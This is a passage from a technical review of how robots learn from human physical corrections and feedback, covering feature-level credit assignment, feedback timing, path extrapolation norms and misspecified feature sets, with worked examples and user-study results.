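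Computing $J_i$ takes too long for an arm in motion, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. Each $J_i$ then becomes a list of zeros with a single 1, and the calculation shrinks to picking the feature that changed the most:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i|\Delta\Phi_i|,\qquad \theta_{i^*}\leftarrow\hat\theta_{i^*}+\alpha\,\Delta\Phi_{i^*}$$

All other weights stay the same. This works only if the features are on comparable scales. If the robot measured tilt in degrees and height in metres, it would select tilt nearly every time.

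The shortcut can also pick the wrong feature when one change physically causes another. Suppose the arm is built so that a higher weight on closeness to the table would lower the cup and also make it lean, with $J_{\text{table}}=(0.8,0.5)$ and $J_{\text{lean}}=(0.5,0.4)$. A push with $\Delta\Phi=(0.4,0.5)$ scores 0.57 for the table and 0.40 for the lean, so the full calculation picks the table. The shortcut picks the lean because the push changed that feature more, by 0.5 compared with 0.4.

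### One push under both rules

Suppose the cup has a straw in it. The robot has one feature for how close the cup is to the table and one for how far the cup leans towards the person, and both weights start at zero. A push produces $\Delta\Phi=(0.6,0.2)$, and $\alpha=0.5$.

| | Weights after the push | If the lean was accidental | If the person meant both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | (0.3, 0.1) | leans the cup for no reason | right on both |
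| One-at-a-time | (0.3, 0) | right on both | still ignores the lean |

Suppose the lean was accidental and the right weights are (0.3, 0). The push still improved the all-at-once robot, moving its weights from 0.3 away from the right ones to 0.1 away. But the robot will lean the cup on later paths whenever it can gain a unit of lean by giving up less than a third of a unit of closeness. The person can cancel this with a second push that changes only the lean, by −0.2.

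Suppose the person also wanted the straw within reach, so that the right weights are (0.3, 0.1). All-at-once learning reaches these weights with one push. The one-at-a-time robot needs another push that mainly changes the lean, and $\Delta\Phi=(0,0.2)$ would be enough.

So either mistake requires one more correction in this example, but the all-at-once robot spoils something it was doing properly, while the one-at-a-time robot fails to fix something that was already wrong. One-at-a-time learning does worst when the accident is larger than the intended change. With $\Delta\Phi=(0.2,0.6)$ and an accidental lean, it ends at (0, 0.3), having learned only the accident. All-at-once learning ends at (0.1, 0.3), which at least includes some of what the person wanted.

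### A clumsy simulated corrector

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation of a point robot carrying coffee across a plane. Its features were path length, closeness to the table and distance from the person. The weight on path length was fixed. The right weights for the other two were 0.5 for the table and 0 for the person, and the robot started with 0 for both.

When a simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, the two rules produced identical behaviour, because the person never changed the distance from their body by mistake and all-at-once learning had no accidental change to learn from. A second simulated person made random errors and tended to pull the cup towards their own body. Over 100 runs, this person corrected the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. The all-at-once robot learned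 early that closeness to the person mattered, and the person struggled to undo this in the second half of the task.

This is a fair demonstration of unintended learning, but the set-up suits the one-at-a-time rule very well. Only one weight needed to change, and the bias fell on a feature that the person didn't care about. The simulation didn't include a case where someone wanted to correct two features with one push.

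### Twelve people and two tasks

The experiment with real people did include a task with two faults. Twelve members of the University of California, Berkeley community, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed arm that was putting a cup on a table. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high and only the table weight was wrong. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so both weights were wrong. Every participant did both tasks with both rules, in a two-by-two design.

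| | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and right weights | no significant difference | one-at-a-time better |
| Table feature on the final learned path | all-at-once better | one-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | one-at-a-time better | one-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer with one-at-a-time | fewer with one-at-a-time |

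When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning matched the right weights much better than all-at-once learning (p < 0.0001). When only the table weight was wrong, it protected the cup angle, which was already right, but learned the table feature less accurately (p < 0.001). It made fewer updates in the wrong direction on both tasks, for the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and for the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02).

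Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot better at updating what they had meant to change (p = 0.031) and less likely to make them undo changes (p < 0.01). However, they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it, and they pushed about as long and as hard under both rules, with no significant difference. The regret of the paths the arm followed was also similar overall. The benefit was mostly in what the robot had learned by the end, which would matter more for the next delivery than for the current one.

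One-at-a-time learning did worse on the table feature in the task where only that feature needed fixing. This is odd, because the assumption that people mean one thing should have fitted that task best. A possible reason is that some pushes turned the cup more than they lowered it. The one-at-a-time robot would then have attributed the whole push to the cup angle and learned nothing about the table, while the all-at-once robot would still have raised the table weight a little. Losey and colleagues don't test this explanation. They suggest that one-at-a-time learning is more useful when people have several things to teach, and they leave open which rule is better for simple tasks.

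### Do people mean one thing at a time?

The study can't show whether people naturally correct one feature at a time, because the researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it interpreted their pushes, although they didn't tell them to teach in any particular way. A person has no reason to lower the cup first and straighten it afterwards unless they know that the robot learns only from the largest change.

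The assumption also requires the person's one wish to match one of the robot's features. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 15 non-expert drivers correct a simulated car with a steering wheel and spoken comments. The car's features included its distance from traffic cones, its distance from puddles and its position in the lane. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which expresses one wish but doesn't correspond to any single feature. If a wish matches no feature at all, the robot will still measure some change in the features it has, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) found that such changes are large enough to cause significant unintended learning.

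QuickLAP also assumes that people attend to particular aspects of behaviour, but allows for more than one at a time. A language model reads the person's comment and marks every feature it seems to concern, and the robot applies $\Delta\Phi$ almost entirely to those. In simulated driving past a cone and a puddle, this selection alone cut the error in the weights from 0.5941 to 0.3034. In a simulated arm task, where moving away from an obstacle also meant moving away from the goal, it barely reduced the error, from 0.1018 to 0.1000. When the language model also proposed how far to move each weight, the errors fell to 0.0761 in the driving task and 0.0444 in the arm task. Credit assignment therefore takes more than choosing the right features, because the size of a feature's change on one path is only a rough guide to how much the person cares about it.

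A robot can also avoid choosing by keeping track of how sure it is about each weight. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* gives the example of a robot that somebody pushes away from a laptop. A table stands nearby, so the robot also learns to avoid the table, although the person may be happy for it to carry coffee over the table. The proposed remedy is a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an uncertain estimate with noisy measurements. It replaces the single number $\alpha$ with a matrix $K$:

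$$\theta\leftarrow\hat\theta+K\,\Delta\Phi$$

In the simplest case, each weight affects only its own feature, the person's wishes stay constant, and their imprecision has variance 1. The multiplier for weight $i$ is then $P_i/(P_i+1)$, where $P_i$ is the variance of the robot's estimate of that weight. Suppose the robot is unsure about closeness to the table ($P=1$) but confident about the lean ($P=0.01$). The push $(0.6,0.2)$ changes the weights by about $(0.3,0.002)$, almost the same as in one-at-a-time learning. If the robot is equally unsure about both weights ($P=1$), the changes are $(0.3,0.1)$, the same as in all-at-once learning.

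The full method also keeps the derivatives that one-at-a-time learning leaves out, so it can account for features that change together. In simulations with a biased corrector, who moved only the worst point on each path, it learned the weights faster and with less regret than the Preference Perceptron. However, its protection against accidents depends on its confidence being accurate. A robot that is wrongly sure about the lean will hardly respond to a person who wants it changed.

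### Pushes that make sense only together

People sometimes knowingly accept side effects they don't want when they correct a robot. For example, two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on a table, and a person wants it in a basket on the other side. The person can push only one arm at a time, so moving the first arm towards the basket squeezes or stretches the bag until moving the second restores its shape. The person accepts this brief distortion because they have no other way to redirect the bag.

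Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, use this example to show what goes wrong when a robot interprets each push separately. The usual method multiplies the probabilities of the individual pushes:

$$P(\xi_h^1,\ldots,\xi_h^K\mid\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{K}P(\xi_h^t\mid\xi_r^t,\theta)$$

Here $K$ is the number of corrections. The first push leaves the bag with a worse shape, so the robot takes it as evidence that the shape doesn't matter. The second push comes too late to remove that evidence.

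Li and colleagues instead give the whole sequence one score, which they call accumulated evidence:

$$D(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{K}\delta^{K-t}R(\xi_h^t;\theta)-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{K}\lVert a_h^t\rVert^2$$

The first sum adds up the reward of the path after every push, with $\delta$ setting how much the earlier paths count. The second subtracts the person's effort, where $a_h^t$ is the force of push $t$ and $\gamma$ sets its cost. The robot then compares this score with $D^*(\theta)$, the highest score that anyone with weights $\theta$ could have achieved with the same number of pushes:

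$$P(\xi_h^1,\ldots,\xi_h^K\mid\theta)\approx\frac{\exp D(\theta)}{\exp D^*(\theta)}$$

Because the robot compares the observed pushes with the best possible sequence, unavoidable distortion doesn't count against the objective that protects the bag. In an invented example, the observed pushes score 5 for somebody who cares about the bag's shape, which is the best possible score because some distortion was unavoidable. The same pushes score 7 for somebody who doesn't care about the shape, but that person could have scored 8 by pushing less carefully. The robot now favours the objective that protects the bag by a factor of about 2.7, even though the observed pushes earn a lower reward under it.

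Finding $D^*(\theta)$ is slow because it means searching over both the timing and the force of every push. Li and colleagues do this in advance for a limited set of candidate objectives, by sampling the times at random and then optimising the forces. During the task, the robot only has to compute $D(\theta)$ and look up $D^*(\theta)$.

The researchers compared their method, which uses the sequence of pushes, with one that treats pushes as independent and one that uses only the final corrected path. Fifteen people first corrected simulated robots in a web browser, using arrow keys to steer them to the right goal and away from a danger zone. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, since people could correct the route almost perfectly. With two robots that had to keep their distance from each other, the final-path method became much less accurate, and the sequence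 method did best.

Nine people then carried out the grocery task with two real arms, five times each. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates.

| Method | Right objective identified |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.22% |
| Final path only | 53.33% |
| Each push separately | 31.11% |

Interpreting the pushes separately was no better than guessing at random, which would be right about a third of the time. Additional corrections made the results worse. The independent method sometimes gave the right objective a high probability at first, then lowered it as more pushes arrived. More corrections help only if the robot's model of how people make them is roughly right.

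The experiment is a strong but narrow test of the independence assumption. The researchers chose a task in which no single push could be right, and the three candidates included the true objective. They didn't test one-at-a-time learning, which could have done better than the independent method by ignoring the distortion whenever the change in the bag's direction was larger. But it would have treated the distortion as an accident and learned nothing about the bag from that push. The sequence method can learn that the shape matters from how the person repairs it afterwards.

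### What later work kept

Later work has kept the feature difference more often than the limit of one feature. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) keep the $\Delta\Phi$ update and add a term produced by a neural network. They train the network beforehand on simulated people who push too hard or in slightly wrong directions, so that as many imperfect pushes as possible move the weights closer to the right ones. The added term can never be larger than the original update, so it cannot override the person's push.

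Twelve people at Virginia Tech used StROL and two older rules, one of them one-at-a-time learning, to teach a robot arm to carry a cup past a pitcher in tasks with three or four features. StROL led to significantly less regret and needed less correction time than either older rule. With the older rules, some participants kept correcting for a long time and still had high regret, and others gave up after a few pushes. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one-at-a-time learning filters out clumsy input, but point out that it also slows learning, because the robot can adjust only one weight per step. StROL's advantage depends on how well the designer anticipates people's preferences. In a simulated arm task where the designer's expectations were wrong, it did about as well as the older rules.

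Other researchers have tried to reduce the ambiguity before the robot decides which feature was wrong. Ngui and colleagues mention the one-feature rule as earlier work, but their own method holds the robot's motion fixed while the person rearranges the scene. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* names the features it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that edits the robot's features in response to typed corrections.

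*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) takes from coactive learning only the assumption that the corrected behaviour is better than what the robot had planned, not necessarily the best possible. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, Wang and Fitzgerald train a neural network, rather than a weighted sum, to give the corrected path a higher average value than the planned one. Comparisons between corrected and planned behaviour were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. The network has no list of feature weights to update all at once or one at a time. But if every correction in the data leaves a cup both lower and more tilted, the network can still satisfy every comparison by assigning a higher value to tilt.

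## Which moment was wrong, and how far the fix spreads within a task

A robot arm may drift towards a laptop for a few seconds before someone pushes it away. The push comes at one moment, but the mistake began earlier, and the person probably wants more than that moment to change. Even if the robot correctly infers that the push was about the laptop, it still has to determine which part of its movement was wrong and how much of the path around the corrected point to change.

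### Late feedback

The simplest correction is pressing a key that means "bad". People need a fraction of a second to see an action, judge it and press the key. By then, a learner that acts several times a second is already taking another action. If it applies the correction to its current action, it will often correct the wrong one.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this delay in TAMER, a method for training software agents with "good" and "bad" keys. They assume that each press concerns a single action, but that the learner can't tell which. They describe the person's reaction time by a probability density $f(x)$, where $x$ is the number of seconds before the press, and give step $k$ the credit

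$$c_k=\int_{t_{k-1}}^{t_k}f(x)\,dx$$

Here $t_k$ and $t_{k-1}$ are the times the step began and ended, counted back from the press. The credits add up to 1, and each is the probability that the person meant that step.

One of their test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the press comes just as a step ends, the credit is divided as follows.

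| Seconds before the press | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 |

TAMER then averages the features of these steps, weighted by credit, and treats the press as a verdict on the average:

$$\bar\phi=\sum_k c_k\phi_k,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\hat\theta+\alpha\,(h-\hat\theta\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

The list $\phi_k$ holds the features of step $k$, $h$ is the value of the press (say, −1 for "bad"), and $\hat\theta\cdot\bar\phi$ is the feedback the learner expected. From then on, the learner picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone expect a trainer to consider an action's long-term effects before judging it.

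After a single press, this way of dividing credit lowers the weights of lasting circumstances more than the weight of a brief mistake. Suppose all the weights start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.4, and somebody presses "bad" because the car accelerated the wrong way during one step with a credit of 0.375. The weight of the feature for that mistake falls by 0.15. The weight of a feature that was present throughout, such as being on the left-hand hill, falls by 0.4, although the hill had nothing to do with the mistake. Later presses can undo this if the car also makes the mistake elsewhere or does well on the left-hand hill.

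Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents this way. For the first five episodes, their agents did better on average than an autonomous learning algorithm that Knox and Stone had tuned for twenty episodes. They didn't compare the method with a version that left out the credit calculation, so it is hard to say how much the calculation contributed.

Reaction time is the shortest of the delays. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress had stalled, which may be well after the mistake that caused the stall.

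Late corrections can also teach the wrong lesson. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid hitting trees, but it may not learn to stay on its path. If it doesn't, it will keep drifting and need the same last-second repair again.

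Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a walking humanoid figure, with a computer program as the expert. The learner only copied the expert's actions after each takeover. With equal amounts of data, its average reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in promptly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

Blaming every one of the 30 steps before a takeover worked poorly when Zhu and colleagues tried it, apparently because those steps included good driving as well as bad. Their own method compares whole windows of steps. If a distracted expert stepped in after one window, and an equally or more attentive expert let another pass, the first must have the lower total reward. The learner fits per-step rewards that agree with as many of these comparisons as possible. Ordinary driving in lane also occurs in many windows that nobody interrupted, so it can't explain the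 interruptions, and the drifting gets the low reward.

The method requires experts to rate how late they intervened, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash). Human experts supervised a simulated car on a busy four-lane highway. The car trained with this method crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 83% to 100% for the four alternatives. The advantage was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 30% to 40%) and at an intersection (40% against 44% to 46%). When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with the level of attentiveness they had asked of them, the highway failure rate rose to 58%. The highway result took more than 2,200 interventions. With only one, the learner would have no other windows from which to learn that driving in lane was harmless.

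### The same step, praised and then punished

Even a perfectly timed "bad" doesn't have a fixed meaning. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more from a learner as it improves, but they hadn't tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people recruited online to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (scored −50) to praise and treats (scored 50).

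The dog's behavior was scripted rather than learned. In the first two rounds, it depended on the participant's group. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The scores below are for the dog's first step in that round.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
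|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other groups (p < 0.01), which didn't differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage:

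$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The symbol $\pi$ is the learner's current behaviour. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward it can expect from situation $s$ if it behaves as usual, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first and then behaves as usual. The advantage is therefore how much more reward the learner can expect from taking $a$ first than from behaving as usual throughout. Suppose that crossing the green is worth 1 to the trainer, the detour 4 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 3 for a dog that always crosses the green and −6 for a dog that always takes the shortest route.

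For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is zero, yet the participants who saw this dog gave the lowest mean score of the three groups. So the advantage explains why the score changed sign after bad behaviour, but not why people punished a dog for doing as well as usual. The researchers had told all participants that the dog should learn the fastest safe route, and they were probably judging it partly by that fixed standard and partly by its past behaviour.

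TAMER assumes that a given action always deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues built a case in which this assumption makes a robot forget what it has learned. They wanted a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large total, to teach it to stay when it saw the ball, and then taught it to approach the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. After they gave it one small reward for staying, it moved forward.

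Suppose, for example, that the robot predicts feedback of 8 for staying and 5 for moving. A reward of 1 is 7 less than it predicted, so with a step size of 0.5 its estimate for staying falls from 8 to 4.5, below its estimate for moving. The trainer gave a small reward because the robot had nearly finished learning, but the robot treats it as evidence that staying is worth less. Trainers commonly give less feedback as a learner improves, so a learner that takes feedback as a fixed reward will tend to lower its estimates for the actions it has mastered.

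The researchers' alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't predict feedback at all. It uses each signal $f$ to adjust the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ that the learner repeats the action:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

The fraction is the direction in which the parameters $\theta$ must change to make $a$ more likely. So any positive signal, however small, makes the action more likely, and any negative signal makes it less likely. If the feedback really is an advantage, the learner's behaviour converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

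COACH also lets the trainer decide how far back a signal reaches. On the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the researchers allowed for reaction time by applying each signal to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. Actions before that one received a share of the signal that shrank by a constant factor per step. For signals of +1 and −1 the factor was 0.95, so the share halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a signal of +4 the factor was 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve, and a single +4 rewarded almost everything the robot had done since training began.

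MacGlashan and colleagues used this to teach the robot to drive to the cylinder. They first trained it to follow the ball, then led it to the cylinder with the ball and gave it +4 on arrival. Afterwards it drove to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three that didn't involve combining earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training, so the results show what a trainer who understands the algorithm can achieve.

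COACH uses feedback to change what the learner does without inferring a standard, so tapering praise can't lead it to infer the wrong one. But because it keeps no estimate of what the person would say, it has nothing to learn from once the person leaves. A 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward this field's central theoretical contribution, but many applications need a standard that still applies after the trainer has left.

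*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) trains a reward model on feedback whose meaning drifts. The feedback consists of ratings that 50 people gave while watching agents learn three video games, for five or ten minutes per game. The same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, because people may welcome exploration early on and object to it later, though careless rating would produce a similar pattern. Their method compares only scores given close together in time. It turns ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, into 45 pairwise comparisons of which behaviour was better, counting near-equal scores as ties. A reward model trained on these comparisons guided further learning better than one trained to predict the scores, provided that the person's ratings were of good quality. Combining the models of all the raters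 made the method more reliable.

Comparisons have their own problem if people judge actions by how far they fall short of the best one. On that scale the best action in any situation scores zero and all the others are negative. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner can treat such scores as rewards without harm if it has learned them exactly. But comparing stretches of equal length reveals only differences between scores, so the learner might be adding the same amount to every score. If it adds 0.5, each good step gets a reward of 0.5, and a robot that can move in a circle will collect more reward by never finishing the task. If it subtracts 0.5, every step gets a negative reward, and the robot will end the task as soon as it can, even if the person wanted it to continue.

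Treating the scores as rewards, rather than picking the best-scoring action, changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs in small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, performance changed in the direction predicted from the bias towards or away from finishing. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and Llama 2 avoided this bias by scoring each reply separately. With no later steps to add up, the choice is the same whether a score is treated as a reward or as a shortfall from the best reply.

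### What the moment of a push adds

Since people decide when to step in, the timing of a correction may carry information. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether timing helps a robot work out where the person wants it to go. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it put blocks into matching holes. The blocks came in four shapes, with four coloured holes for each shape. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from them, but it was actually following planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Participants could grab the arm at any time, and the analysis used only the first correction in each trial.

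The researchers compared three ways of inferring the goal. The first uses only the time $t_c$ at which the person stepped in. A neural network learns from seven properties of the robot's motion, such as how closely its direction matches that of a natural movement towards the goal, how likely someone with goal $g$ would be to step in at each moment. The second uses only the position $s$ at which the person grabbed the gripper and the speed and direction of their first movement. The third combines the two:

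$$P(g\mid t_c,s,\xi_r)\propto P(t_c\mid g,\xi_r)^{0.8}\,P(s\mid g)^{0.2}$$

The timing of a push can help show which hole a person wants. Suppose the arm is heading for the blue hole and has just passed the red one. If people who want the red hole push at this moment 30% of the time and people who want the green hole do so 10% of the time, the push triples the odds of red over green, even before it moves the arm.

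When Wang and colleagues left out corrections from the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the robot's path, the combined method came closer to the true goals than either of the others. When they included the latest corrections, it did worse than position and direction alone. Many participants waited until the arm was almost at a hole, and the place where they grabbed it already revealed the goal. The fixed exponents may also have made the combined method less accurate. The researchers chose 0.8 by testing corrections from the first 80% of the path, and a robot could reasonably rely less on timing as it gets closer to a hole.

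Timing also added nothing once the correction was over. People usually let go of the gripper very near the hole they wanted, so the release point alone nearly identified it. Wang and colleagues suspect that timing would remain useful in tasks where the end of a correction reveals less about its purpose. In their task, the robot only had to infer the location of a definite endpoint. By contrast, when someone pushes the cup away from a laptop halfway along its route, the release point shows where the cup should be at that moment but not what should happen before and after.

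In the study, the network with all seven properties predicted interventions better than one that used only the standard noisily rational measure, which here depended on how much longer the robot's route was becoming. This casts doubt on the common assumption that this measure alone explains why people step in. People also responded to whether the arm was moving smoothly and pointing towards the goal. Removing the arm's distance from the goal improved most of the predictions.

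### From one point to a whole path

*Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) removes the uncertainty about timing by having the person watch the whole path, pick any point on it and move the arm to where it should have been. The robot then has the exact moment the person chose, but only one point of the path they had in mind.

This calls for a different kind of spreading from TAMER's. TAMER assumes that only one of several steps was wrong but can't identify which, so it shares the signal among them. Here, one point is known to be wrong, and its neighbours probably are too.

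Zhang and Dragan's answer is to make the smallest change to the path that passes through the corrected point and leaves the start and the goal where they were. Let $d=\xi_h-\xi_r$ be the change at each point from the robot's path to the one it attributes to the person. If the person moves point $t$ by an amount $\delta$, the robot solves

$$\max_d\;-\tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}A\,d\qquad\text{subject to } d_t=\delta,\;d_0=0,\;d_T=0$$

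The matrix $A$ defines the norm, which is the rule for measuring how large a change is. To solve the problem, add each condition to the objective with its own multiplier, $m_t$, $m_0$ or $m_T$, and set the slope to zero. This gives

$$d=A^{-1}\,(m_0,0,\ldots,0,m_t,0,\ldots,0,m_T)^{\top}$$

and the three conditions determine the multipliers. The expression has the same form as Losey and O'Malley's path-bending formula, except that the path must pass exactly through the corrected point, however hard the person pushed.

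Suppose the person moves the middle point of a five-point path sideways by 1. Under the Euclidean norm, $A$ is the identity matrix and the size of a change is the sum of the points' squared movements. Moving any other point would make the change larger, so the smallest change that includes the correction is $(0,0,1,0,0)$. Jain and colleagues had implicitly chosen this norm for their robots, whose paths consisted of a few points far apart.

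The velocity norm measures the differences between neighbouring points instead. Its matrix has 2 on the diagonal, −1 beside it and 0 elsewhere. At the second point, which is neither corrected nor fixed, setting the slope to zero gives

$$2d_1-d_0-d_2=0$$

Since $d_0=0$ and $d_2=1$, the second point moves by 0.5. The fourth does the same by symmetry, so the answer is $(0,0.5,1,0.5,0)$. Each answer is the smaller change under the norm used to find it.

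| Change to the path | Size under the Euclidean norm | Size under the velocity norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1 |

Zhang and Dragan also try a family of norms between and beyond these, in which the influence of one point on another follows a bell curve with an adjustable width. The width determines how local the repair is within the task. On the five-point path, the neighbours move by about 0.14 with a width of half a step and by about 0.54 with a width of one step.

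It also affects what the robot learns for later tasks, because the robot next compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights as in the previous section. Suppose the path passes a laptop at its middle point and a vase, on the opposite side, at its second point. The person moves the middle point away from the laptop without thinking about the vase. The features are the distance from the laptop at the middle point and the distance from the vase at the second point.

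| | Change in the two distances | Weights after an all-at-once update with $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Velocity norm | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.25) |

With the velocity norm, the robot has learned to prefer paths near vases, even though the person never touched the part of the path beside the vase. The robot's own extrapolation moved that part closer to the vase, and the robot then treated the change as something the person wanted. One-at-a-time learning would ignore the vase here because the distance from the laptop changed more, but it would fail if the extrapolated path passed several vases and the total change in distance from them was larger.

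The narrow spread can mislead the robot too. If the laptop is long enough to lie beside the middle three points, the person surely wants all three to move, and the total change is 2 under the velocity norm but only 1 under the Euclidean norm. Moving a single point also puts a jolt in the path. If the robot has a feature for smooth motion, the Euclidean norm makes the person seem to have given up more smoothness than they did, and the robot lowers the weight on smoothness without good reason.

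### Simulated clutter and real users

Zhang and Dragan first compared the norms in simulated scenes with different kinds of objects. Each kind was a feature, and the arm had to avoid some kinds and stay close to others. They varied the number of kinds and the number of objects of each kind, and generated 25 scenes for every combination. A simulated user who knew the ideal path corrected the robot's path at the point where the two differed most. They tuned the learning rate separately for each norm, since a correction that spreads further along the path changes more of it and so moves the weights more.

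In scenes with few objects and few kinds of object, wide spreading brought the robot closer to the best achievable reward. As the scenes filled up, narrow spreading became more effective. A wide bend in a cluttered scene passes many objects unrelated to the correction, as in the vase example, so the robot more often updated the wrong weights. The velocity norm compared fairly well with the Euclidean norm except in scenes with both many objects and many kinds of object.

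The user study involved 26 students at the University of California, Berkeley, 15 of them with a technical background. They taught a seven-jointed arm to keep a cup close to the table, above the table and away from a laptop. Everyone used both norms, making up to five corrections with each. Some participants could correct any point on the robot's path, and others had to correct the point where it differed most from the ideal path the researchers had shown them. Each participant worked in one of two scenes, one chosen because it might favour corrections that spread widely and the other because it might need more local ones.

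| Measure | Effect of the norm | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the robot's planned paths | F(1,277) = 48.33 | < 0.0001 |
| Extrapolated path matched what I had in mind | F(1,22) = 37.12 | < 0.0001 |
| Planned path matched what I had in mind | F(1,22) = 11.22 | 0.0029 |
| Robot understood the task by the end | F(1,22) = 6.67 | 0.017 |
| I had to keep correcting the robot | F(1,22) = 11.29 | 0.0028 |
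| Easy to anticipate the robot's response | F(1,22) = 25.20 | < 0.0001 |
| I knew what to do to get the task right | F(1,22) = 16.02 | 0.0006 |
| Robot improved over time | F(1,22) = 3.13 | 0.091 |
| Easy to interact with physically | F(1,22) = 0.08 | 0.78 |

The velocity norm did better on every measure that showed a significant difference. The ratings of the extrapolated path are the most direct evidence of how far a correction should spread, because participants judged the path before the robot turned it into weights. They evidently expected the rest of the path to follow the point they had moved.

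The gain in reward was significant in one scene and only marginal in the other, so the Euclidean norm didn't do better even in the scene that the researchers had picked as a likely case for local corrections. But a scene with three features and one laptop is sparse compared with those in the simulations, and the study doesn't show whether real users would have the same trouble in a cluttered one.

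Participants who chose the point themselves taught the robot better than those who had to correct the largest error (p = 0.041), although they rated the extrapolated paths lower. People seem to have some sense of which points are good for teaching, and these aren't necessarily the points that are convenient for measuring error.

The robot in these experiments used one norm for a whole session. Someone who corrects its path in the middle of a long, empty stretch and then in a narrow gap between two vases probably wants a wide bend the first time and a small one the second. Zhang and Dragan propose that robots learn the norm from the person, but a single corrected point fits every norm equally well, because each produces a path through that point.

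## When the learner has no feature for the mistake

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee at a slant, and someone twists its wrist until the cup is upright. The robot has a feature for closeness to the table but none for the cup's angle. The twist also lowers the cup slightly, so the robot raises the weight on closeness. On its next trip, it carries the cup lower and at the same slant.

The rules for credit assignment can't prevent this, because they choose among the robot's features and the right one isn't there. Roboticists call this problem hypothesis-space misspecification, meaning that what the person wants is outside the set of criteria the learner can consider. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve it either, because a robot that gives every candidate criterion a probability only compares the candidates with each other. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't show that every candidate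 is wrong.

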